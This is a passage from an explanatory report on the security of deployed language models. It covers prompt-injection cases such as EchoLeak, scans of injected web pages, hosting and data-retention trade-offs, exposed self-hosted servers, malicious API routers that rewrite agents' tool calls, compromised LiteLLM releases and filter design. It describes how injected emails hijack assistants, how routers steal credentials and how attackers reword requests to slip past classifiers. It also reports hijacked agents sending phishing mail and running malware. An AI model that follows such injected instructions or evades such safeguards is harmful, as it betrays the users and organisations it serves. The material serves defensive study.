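Other kinds of harm require only that the agent read untrusted text and be able to take an action, or influence a decision, that matters. A job candidate can rig a shortlist without taking any data out of the recruiter's system, and an agent that can delete files can destroy them without sending data anywhere.

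### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves an organisation's material to answer its employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, discovered the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports their finding that an attacker could use an email to extract any data in Copilot's context. The attacker did not need an account with the victim's organisation or a click from the victim.

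All three of Willison's conditions were present: Copilot could retrieve private material, it read email from outside, and the researchers found a way to get data out. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz reported. For about four months before that, only Microsoft could fix the flaw, and most customers did not know about it. The company published an advisory in June as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Microsoft also said that attackers had not obtained sensitive customer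 data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public websites are the easiest place to look for real injections. Two large scans found many attempts but little serious crime. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections.

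Website owners wrote much of this text to obstruct or control automated visitors. About 8,900 injections were meant to disrupt a model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to expose it as a bot, and 1,500 to promote a product, site or person. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or a system prompt. An injection could have more than one purpose.

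Few of these injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections from their collection on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which suggests that developers lose some protection when they remove that structure before giving a page to a model.

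Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scan of archived web pages, published in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and none of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025 appeared in significant numbers. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

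Both scans started from known phrases, so they would miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. Neither covered private email or company documents, where a thief has more to gain than on a public page. For these reasons, the scans finding almost no data theft is weak evidence about the risk to an email assistant.

Security companies report more criminal activity, though they also sell protection against it. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, described web pages designed to trigger payments, destroy data or get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of the advertising attack working on a deployed system. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection shows only that a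 filter flagged some text, which may have been harmless or failed to affect the model.

Criminals also appear to expect a market for injection tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw them advertised on closed criminal forums, some by subscription. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and attackers can use their own agents to cut the cost of attacks.

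## How running a model on someone else's systems changes the risk

The claim that a language model is riskier on someone else's systems combines five separate risks: queries from strangers, connections to outside content and services, data leaving the organisation, dependence on filters and model versions that the organisation cannot inspect, and flaws that affect many customers at once. Some of these come with any hosted model, but others depend on what the organisation builds and can also affect a model it runs itself.

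### Queries from strangers

Anyone with an account at a provider can query its models, but the account doesn't give them access to another customer's application. A business exposes its own system to strangers when it puts a chatbot on a public website. Those strangers can then try to jailbreak the chatbot, whether the provider or the business hosts the model.

Hosting adds a possible penalty for the business. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, holds customers responsible for whatever their end users submit. AWS may ask a customer about suspected violations, and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. A few persistent jailbreakers could therefore cause a business to lose its chatbot even if all their attempts fail.

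Public access also lets attackers practise. Someone who knows which hosted model an email assistant uses can open an account and test injected emails on that model before sending one, though the provider might notice. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise unseen on a private copy. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that people can study a downloaded model at length offline and develop attacks specific to it.

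### Who receives the data

Using a hosted model requires sending data outside the organisation, including any emails or documents the application has retrieved, so the customer has to trust the recipient even if no attack takes place. Microsoft, which sells Claude models to its own cloud customers, restricted its staff's use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over Anthropic's retention of prompts, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

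It isn't always obvious which company receives a customer's prompts. AWS copies the models it resells into accounts that its Bedrock team runs and the models' developers cannot access. Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. But Anthropic operates the Claude models that Microsoft sells, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains. Some of them run on Microsoft's machines, and others, including every Fable model, run only on Anthropic's. So when a company buys an OpenAI model and a Claude model through Azure, two firms process its prompts even though it gets a single bill.

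The table shows what each party can technically do, which is often more than its contract allows. "Operator" means the company that runs a resold model, usually the cloud company but sometimes the developer.

| Arrangement | Read prompts | Install text filters | Read internal signals | Keep logs | Change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
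| Developer's API | The organisation and the developer | Both, each on its own side | The developer | Both | The developer |
| Resold by a cloud company | The organisation and the operator | The organisation, the cloud company and the operator | The operator | The organisation and the operator | The developer supplies new versions and the operator installs them |
| Finished application or router | The vendor or router, and the operator behind it | Each company on the route; the customer only where the product allows it | The company that runs the model | Each company on the route | The vendor or router can switch models; the developer can change the model itself |

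A customer of a hosted model can screen the text going in and out, but cannot install an activation probe because it has no access to the model's internal signals. The arrangement in the last row also involves the most companies, and a dishonest or compromised router could alter the text as well as read it.

### How cloud companies divide responsibility

In *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS describes security as a responsibility it shares with its customers. AWS is responsible for protecting the infrastructure that runs its services. The customer's responsibilities depend on the service it uses, the sensitivity of its data and the laws that apply to it.

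The customer is responsible for most prompt injection defenses, because the customer decides which emails enter the context and which tools the model can call. Even if AWS's machines are perfectly secure, a model hosted on them could follow instructions hidden in an email and return a tool call that forwards the customer's sales figures to a stranger.

Customers may also have to turn on or configure filters themselves. AWS offers text filters that customers can apply to any model, including one from another developer, using thresholds they set. For one type of Azure deployment, Microsoft screens prompts and answers only if content filtering is on.

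Customers who rely on a well-known model's built-in protection may find that it isn't enough. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, built a customer-service chatbot for an Australian sports retailer and sent it 250 injection attempts. Without added defences, the three models they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, intercepted at most 1.2% of them. The other attacks didn't necessarily all work, since a model could ignore an injected instruction without flagging it. Adding defensive instructions to the system prompt raised the interception rate to at least 99.6%, but the test covered only a fixed set of known attacks.

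### Whether safeguards survive resale

When a cloud company resells a model, the model's learned refusals come with it because they are part of its parameters. Filters and abuse monitoring are separate software that someone has to run on the cloud company's platform.

Anthropic requires safeguards for its most capable models wherever customers buy them. These "Covered Models" include Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default retention period of at least 30 days on every platform. It states that the usage policy, real-time safety classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers temporarily exempt from retention, but it doesn't specify which company runs the classifiers on each cloud.

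The cloud companies do at least part of the monitoring. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms on the Claude models it resells, and keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days. AWS does the same for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, and its staff may review what its classifiers flag. AWS doesn't pass any of the retained text to Anthropic.

For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. This retention does not apply to four models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, whose weights anyone can download. On Azure, Microsoft runs both the real-time filters and the abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models. Its systems may select a sample of suspicious prompts and answers for review, usually by other AI models and sometimes by Microsoft employees.

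A model developer's safeguards can still apply when a cloud company resells the model, but their form depends on the model and the cloud company. Retention rules also change quickly. In April 2026, Bedrock's abuse detection stored no prompts and involved no human review, although AWS could share anonymised classifier statistics with model developers (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). When Fable 5 arrived in June, customers had to accept a setting under which Anthropic would receive their prompts and answers, keep them for 30 days and allow human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. By October, AWS's *Data retention* listed that setting as a legacy option that no longer shared any data, and AWS had taken over the review.

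If a customer approved Bedrock in April on the understanding that nobody would read its prompts, it would have had to reconsider that approval twice within six months to use the newest Claude model. Nothing changed for customers using only older Claude models.

### Abuse monitoring without stored data

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, want a provider to keep none of their data. Providers call this zero data retention. The provider usually stops storing prompts and having people review them, but it can still run automated checks while it processes a request.

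Microsoft says that customers can apply to turn off storage and human review of their prompts and answers, but that software, including AI models, may still examine them as they pass through. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review again.

On Bedrock, a customer can set retention to "none", and AWS then blocks requests to any model that requires retention. Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude models without retention when those models normally require it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists separate steps customers must take for zero retention, so some data may still be retained if an organisation changes only one setting. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for models from other developers.

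Checking each request and then discarding it makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords one request hundreds of times until a version gets through. Any one version might look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can span even more requests and several accounts.

A provider can keep a partial record without keeping the text. For Claude models that run on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic stores classifier scores and identifiers on its own systems, separately from prompts and answers. A series of high scores from one customer could reveal a pattern, though an investigator would have much less evidence than if the text were available.

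Anthropic's proposed solution is to let the customer hold the data. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme, prompts and answers can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse. The software sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the end of December.

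The scheme works well for a bank whose login credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants the warning and can act on it. But if the customer itself is dishonest, warnings about its misuse would go to its own staff, and Anthropic would have to rely on its real-time classifiers and on having chosen its customers carefully.

Zero retention can also make a prompt injection harder for the victim to investigate. If an email tricks an assistant into forwarding a confidential file and the provider has kept nothing, the customer's own logs may hold the only record of which email it was. Anthropic recommends that customers using Claude through Azure keep logs of their activity for at least 30 days.

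### Filters and versions the customer cannot inspect

A provider rarely reveals exactly how its filters work, partly because the details would help attackers. The customer can test a filter from outside, but the provider may change it the following week. The model can change too. Anthropic regularly retires old versions, so a company that has tested its email assistant against injections will eventually have to move to a new model and test the assistant again.

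Governments can interrupt access as well, as the US export controls on Fable 5 did for foreign customers who had done nothing wrong.

An organisation that hosts its own model can keep one version for as long as it likes and inspect every part of the system, but it has to notice flaws and deal with them itself. For a small firm without security specialists, being able to inspect a filter may be worth less than having someone else maintain it.

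### One flaw and many customers

Customers who use the same service share its flaws, as Microsoft's customers did with EchoLeak. Xie and colleagues also warn that when a service keeps several customers' documents on one platform, a prompt injection could expose one business's records to another if the platform fails to separate their data properly.

Self-hosted models share flaws too, because so many organisations download the same ones. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, examined publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were consistently the most common model families, and 48% of the servers used the same compressed model format. A weakness in how models in that format process certain text could affect a large share of these servers at once.

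Vendor-hosted and self-hosted models differ most in what happens after someone finds a flaw. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers at once. No company could do that for thousands of separate Ollama servers, and SentinelLABS could not even classify the networks of nearly a fifth of them.

### What a provider can see and repair

A provider that can read its customers' traffic poses a privacy risk, but it can also recognise an attack on one customer from what it has seen on another. An organisation that hosts its own model sees only its own requests, so it cannot do this. A provider may also notice that several accounts are sending parts of the same project, or that a customer's credentials are suddenly being used for something unusual. Anthropic has seen attempted misuse involving stolen customer credentials and considers such cases hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

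A central fix helps only if the developer makes it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, worked on the new model without any changes. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist the jailbreak, as other developers have done with old families of prompts, but this would not have changed the copies of the earlier model that people had already downloaded.

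The provider of a hosted model can respond to an attack while it prepares a better version of the model. It can block a newly discovered prompt with a filter or close the account that sent it. These measures may be crude, and attackers can often get around them, but the provider can apply them to all its customers on the same day.

### Government tests of open-weight models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several open-weight models without the outside filters that a provider might add. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented servers, as a self-hosting company might. By contrast, it tested American closed models with the same safeguards as their public versions.

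GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that asked it to act as an agent and develop attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

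Other open-weight models have done worse. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

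These evaluations compare different models from different developers, so they don't isolate the effect of hosting. The American models in the GLM-5.2 evaluation had different training and extra filters, and either could explain their better results. A fairer test would run the same open-weight model on a private server and through several hosting companies. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API or any cloud company's, and it cautions that the security results might differ there.

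A self-hosting organisation can also add its own filters, such as a guard model or, because it has the weights, activation probes. It has to choose, install and maintain them itself, whereas a hosted model may come with some already running.

### Self-hosted servers open to the internet

Many organisations and individuals who host their own models have left their servers open to anyone, even though self-hosting is supposed to keep strangers out. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it has no password protection of its own.

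Published counts vary widely because researchers count different things:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) | Public services using any of 15 self-hosting programs | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers seen at any time during 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Ollama servers found by one search in April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
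| LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) | Ollama servers confirmed to need no authentication | 12,269 |

LeakIX's figure is the best guide to how many servers a stranger could use at a given time. SentinelLABS's total includes many machines that appeared only briefly, with 36% of the total seen in just one observation. About 23,000 servers stayed reachable and produced most of the activity. The April search found more than 20 times as many servers as Cisco Talos, a security research group, found with the same search the previous September. Better indexing by the search engine probably explains part of that increase.

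An open server lets a stranger run the model at the owner's expense, for example to write spam. LeakIX warns that a stranger can sometimes also copy a model that the owner has privately fine-tuned. The danger is greater if the model can use tools or retrieve documents, since a stranger could ask it to summarize a confidential project. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, though many of those may not have had any sensitive tools connected.

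People are already looking for exposed AI systems. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs ran decoy servers that imitated such systems and recorded tens of thousands of probes from hundreds of internet addresses. The probes were mostly checks of whether a server was working and which models it offered, not yet attacks.

Self-hosting alone didn't cause these exposures, since a careful owner can require a password or keep the server on a private network. But commercial providers normally check who is making a request, at least for billing. An inexperienced organisation that moves its model in-house to keep its data private may lose that check and accidentally make the data easier to reach.

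### The same email reaches both

Prompt injection depends much less on where the model runs. CAISI links the growing risk to agents that work with outside emails, websites and code repositories. An email assistant has to read incoming mail, so a stranger's message reaches its model whether the model runs on the user's own systems or someone else's.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, running agents in a simulated office and placing injected instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Self-hosting did not stop these instructions from reaching the model, because they were in material the agent was supposed to read. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used software that kept generating and testing new attacks on a single task. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist more of these attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models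 did.

In the earlier DeepSeek evaluation, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In NIST's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. The choice of model made a large difference to this risk, and a company could choose a vulnerable model with either kind of hosting.

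Suppose the organisation from the earlier example moves its email assistant from a cloud company to its own server. The cloud company can no longer read the messages, change the model or close the account. The organisation also loses the company's monitoring and repairs, and has to secure the new server itself. But the assistant still reads strangers' emails, and can still search the mailbox and send what it finds to an outside address. Removing its ability to send data out would make theft much harder on either system, although the cloud company would still receive the employee's messages if the model were hosted there.

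## Intermediaries that can read or alter a model's traffic

When an email assistant reaches its model through a router, the user has to trust the router as much as the model. A careful provider and a well-trained model offer little protection if a company between them and the user is dishonest or compromised.

### Where encryption ends

Applications normally encrypt their traffic with transport layer security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web browsing. TLS hides the text from anyone between the two ends of a connection and lets the application check whose server it has reached. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* why TLS doesn't protect a request from a router. The application's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The answer returns the same way. The router therefore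 has the system prompt, the retrieved emails, the tool calls and any passwords among them in plain text. The application's check still succeeds because the router is the server its developer chose.

Suppose the email assistant's model produces a correct tool call to send the flight number to the employee's partner, and the provider's output filter finds nothing wrong with it. A malicious router could then replace the partner's address with a stranger's, and the vendor's software would send the email there. The model and the filter would both have worked properly, because the router changed the call after the filter checked it. Unlike a prompt injection, a router can change the model's output without influencing the model.

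In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 400 malicious samples inserted by a test router. Without added protections, none of the agents resisted any of the samples.

### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) was the first systematic study of malicious routers. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes their method from the full paper. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched what happened. They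 also exposed login credentials for their own AWS accounts and the key to their own cryptocurrency wallet to the routers, so any use by someone else would reveal a theft.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Inserted it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the test wallet | 0 | 1 |

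The researchers counted a tool call as malicious only if the router had substituted a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The wallet held less than $50.

These numbers are too small to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One malicious router among 28 paid ones is a higher rate than eight among 400 free ones, but a single case could be chance. No paid router misused an AWS credential, but that is not reassuring, because the free routers' rate would predict only about one case among 28.

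The study probably missed some malicious behaviour. One of the two conditional routers did nothing malicious during its first 50 requests, and the other was malicious only when an agent was running without human approval on certain kinds of software project. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met. A router can also copy private text without altering anything, and the customer would see no sign of it.

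The sample came from commodity marketplaces, mostly Chinese-language ones, and excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so it doesn't support an estimate that 2% of all routers are malicious. A large cloud company or an established router operator has the same technical ability to alter an answer, but it could lose contracts and damage its reputation by doing so.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no tampering of this kind in a different part of the market. It tested 20 routers that had English-language sites and accepted credit cards or PayPal, and found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless questions about code and software setup. But the requests contained no planted credentials and the test program never ran a tool, so the tests would probably not have triggered a router set up to attack only valuable targets.

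Four of those routers returned tool calls after the request had explicitly disabled tools. The calls named a dummy tool and did not recur when the researchers repeated the test. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the routers had added the calls or a system further along the route had ignored the instruction.

### Routers behind routers

A customer may not know how many routers handle a request. For example, a reseller on Taobao may buy access from a larger reseller, which sends requests through a commercial router to the company running the model. Each intermediary can read and change the text, but the customer has chosen only the first.

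Liu and colleagues showed how easily a customer's traffic can reach someone the customer never chose. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators used. Strangers then used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven Codex sessions.

They also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which other services began using to carry real customers' traffic. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so a malicious router operator could have run commands on the users' machines without having to disguise them.

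### Two compromised LiteLLM releases

An organisation can avoid unknown operators by running its own router, often with a free program called LiteLLM, but it then depends on the program's maintainers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack and reported it to PyPI.

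According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. But the project advised anyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI during a window of more than five hours that day to check their systems. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. A router is a good target for such a search because it often stores an organisation's keys to several model providers.

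LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service. It also did not affect customers who ran the official container image (a package of the program and everything it needs), because the image used specific versions of its components. The maintainers replaced their credentials, rebuilt the release process and began signing container images so that customers could check where the images came from.

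Seven months later, attackers compromised another release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the key from public view but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to obtain a login token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, which holds its code, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

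Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to request the release and another to approve it. Version 1.107.0 appeared on 21 October. The company froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 45 minutes and removed the container images about an hour later.

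In October the official container images were malicious too, so using them put customers at risk, although it had protected them in March. Signing would not have helped much, because the project's own release system published the malicious version. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have protected customers from both attacks, but it also leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

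Customers also misconfigure routers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM routers reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

### When the model is not the one advertised

A router can also send a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. This matters for security because some models resist prompt injection far better than others, as the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues showed. A company that chose a model for its email assistant because it resists injection would lose that benefit if a router substituted another, and might not notice the change in everyday answers.

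In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of leading models, whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three in depth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, the resellers' versions ranged from slightly less harmful than the official models to nearly twice as harmful.

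Zhang and colleagues tested for substitution by comparing each service's answers to selected prompts with the typical answers of known models. Of 24 models offered by the three resellers, 11 failed. A close match with a different model is good evidence of substitution, but not proof. The results don't apply to routers that publish where they send requests, because the researchers excluded them.

In a newer test, Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through routers and through the official API. Accuracy differed significantly for seven of ten cheap routers and two of ten that charged the official price or more. If price had no effect, a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. One cheap router scored 41% on questions that the official Opus 5 always answered correctly.

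Besides substituting another model, a router may lower scores by adding its own instructions, reducing the effort a model spends on reasoning or causing it to refuse more often. In one case, the difference in scores disappeared when the researchers left out refusals.

Five of the routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The routers could have added hidden instructions or overstated the token count. At least one charged for the extra tokens.

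A customer can't confirm with a single test that a router serves the model it advertises. One full-price router matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round of testing but scored about 25 percentage points below it about two weeks later. Some of its answers treated the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded, which suggests that an older model was answering part of the time.

Partial substitution is also hard to detect. When Wu and colleagues simulated a router that replaced Astra with the related GPT-6 Luna on a quarter of requests, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

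### Fewer intermediaries and checks before a tool call runs

The most direct remedy is to remove the router and connect to the provider or a cloud company. The customer then loses the ability to use one account for many models and to switch automatically when a provider fails. In some countries, the leading providers don't sell direct access. A customer who keeps a router can at least choose one that discloses where it sends requests and offers a contract the customer could enforce.

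The customer's software can also check each tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocked commands that fetched files from unapproved websites or installed unapproved software. Crosley reports that it stopped every malicious call in the researchers' artificial test set and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But it stopped none when the attacker knew about the gate and worked within the approved list.

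A second check scored each call on how suspicious it looked. It caught 89% of the plain attacks but only about half of the disguised or conditional ones, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When set to flag no more than 1% of harmless calls, it caught fewer than half of even the plain attacks. Fu and colleagues likewise found that allowlists and review by a second model reduced the danger but did not remove it.

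These checks are all weak because the software receives only what the router delivers and has no original to compare it with. Tampering is especially hard to detect with an email assistant, since people often have good reason to write to a new address. Asking the employee to confirm each message would help, provided the software shows the address it will use and not just the model's description of it.

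### Short-lived credentials and logs

Credentials that expire quickly and give access to only one system are less useful to an attacker if a router copies them. The key behind the October LiteLLM attack had been public in May and still worked more than four months later, whereas a key that expired within a day would not have. But a thief who acts within minutes can still use a short-lived credential, and expiry does not protect the emails or source code that pass through the router in the same request.

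After an attack, investigators can work out which sessions and credentials were exposed if the customer's software logged each request and answer somewhere the router can't reach. These logs contain the answers the router delivered, which may differ from what the provider sent. To prove that the router changed an answer, the customer would also need the provider's copy, which may not exist under zero data retention.

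### Answers signed by the provider

A digital signature would let the customer's software check that nobody has changed the model's answer. The provider would sign the answer with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could verify the signature. Mail providers already use a similar method to detect altered emails.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a working version for agents. For turn *t* of session *s*, the provider signs

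*b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))*

where *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the answer that the agent will act on, mainly its tool calls. The function *κ* puts each into a standard form, so that a router can rearrange fields or change spacing without spoiling the signature. *H* produces a short code that changes if the content does. A small program on the customer's side recalculates *b* from the request it sent and the answer it received, and passes the tool calls to the agent only if the result matches what the provider signed. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing an old answer.

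A dishonest router could remove the signature, so the customer's program must be set up in advance to reject any answer that arrives unsigned. The program also needs the provider's public key from a source the router doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or a copy installed with the program. The router can still withhold an answer, but the customer will notice.

In tests, the system rejected every altered tool call and no genuine ones, and added less than 0.02% to the response time. It doesn't sign ordinary prose, so a router could still change a written recommendation about which job candidate to interview. A signature alone also doesn't stop the router from reading the exchange. Luo and colleagues offer optional encryption that addresses both problems by hiding everything except the details needed to route the request.

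Guan (2026), who makes a similar proposal in *AEX*, points out that a signature can't show which model weights produced an answer, whether the provider added hidden instructions or whether the signer is honest. Signatures also don't protect against prompt injection. If a stranger's email tricks the model into forwarding sales figures, the provider will still sign that tool call, because the model did produce it.

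The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. Liu and colleagues found that no major provider was signing its tool calls in April 2026. In October, *VeriRouter* (2026) proposed a way for customers to verify how a router chooses models and rewrites requests, but it also relies on providers to sign their answers.

### Sealing the router

In their paper on routers, Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that needs nothing from the provider. Their system, AEGIS, handles the text passing through the router inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the exact program the enclave is running, and the customer's software checks it before sending anything. The rest of the router handles accounts and billing but has no access to the text.

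AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack that the researchers tried, and its router added about six milliseconds to each request. The router's operator can still see the length and timing of messages and choose which provider account to use. The design assumes that the hardware is sound and that someone has checked the program. A dishonest reseller has no reason to install AEGIS, so it protects customers only if they refuse to send their data to routers that can't pass the check.

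## Filters that screen prompts and answers

Securing the route between an application and its model does not stop harmful requests from passing through it. Companies use filters to catch those requests and the harmful answers they may produce. Most filters give a text *x* a score *s(x)* and act when *s(x) ≥ τ*, where *τ* is a threshold. The text may be a prompt, part of an answer, or a prompt and its answer together. A simple rule gives a match a score of 1 and anything else a score of 0. A trained filter's score usually estimates how likely the text is to break a policy. Lowering *τ* catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, because some harmless texts score higher than some attacks.

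### Where a filter sits

An input filter checks the prompt before the model runs. It can stop an attack without the expense of generating an answer, but it has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would do harm. An output filter checks the answer itself, where harmful content is often easier to recognise. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that filters both, and advises customers to configure the two checks separately. The input check looks mainly for attacks and for sensitive data that users shouldn't upload, while the output check looks for leaked data, harmful content and malicious links.

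Agents need more checkpoints. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four: the user's input, the tool call that the agent proposes, the tool's response and the final output. With the email assistant, a filter on the tool call could examine a message before it goes out. Microsoft offers the two tool checks only as a preview, and a customer can easily leave them off by accident, because an agent's own filter settings completely replace those of the model it uses. If the agent's settings leave out the tool checks, nothing scans its tool calls or the tools' responses, whatever the model's settings.

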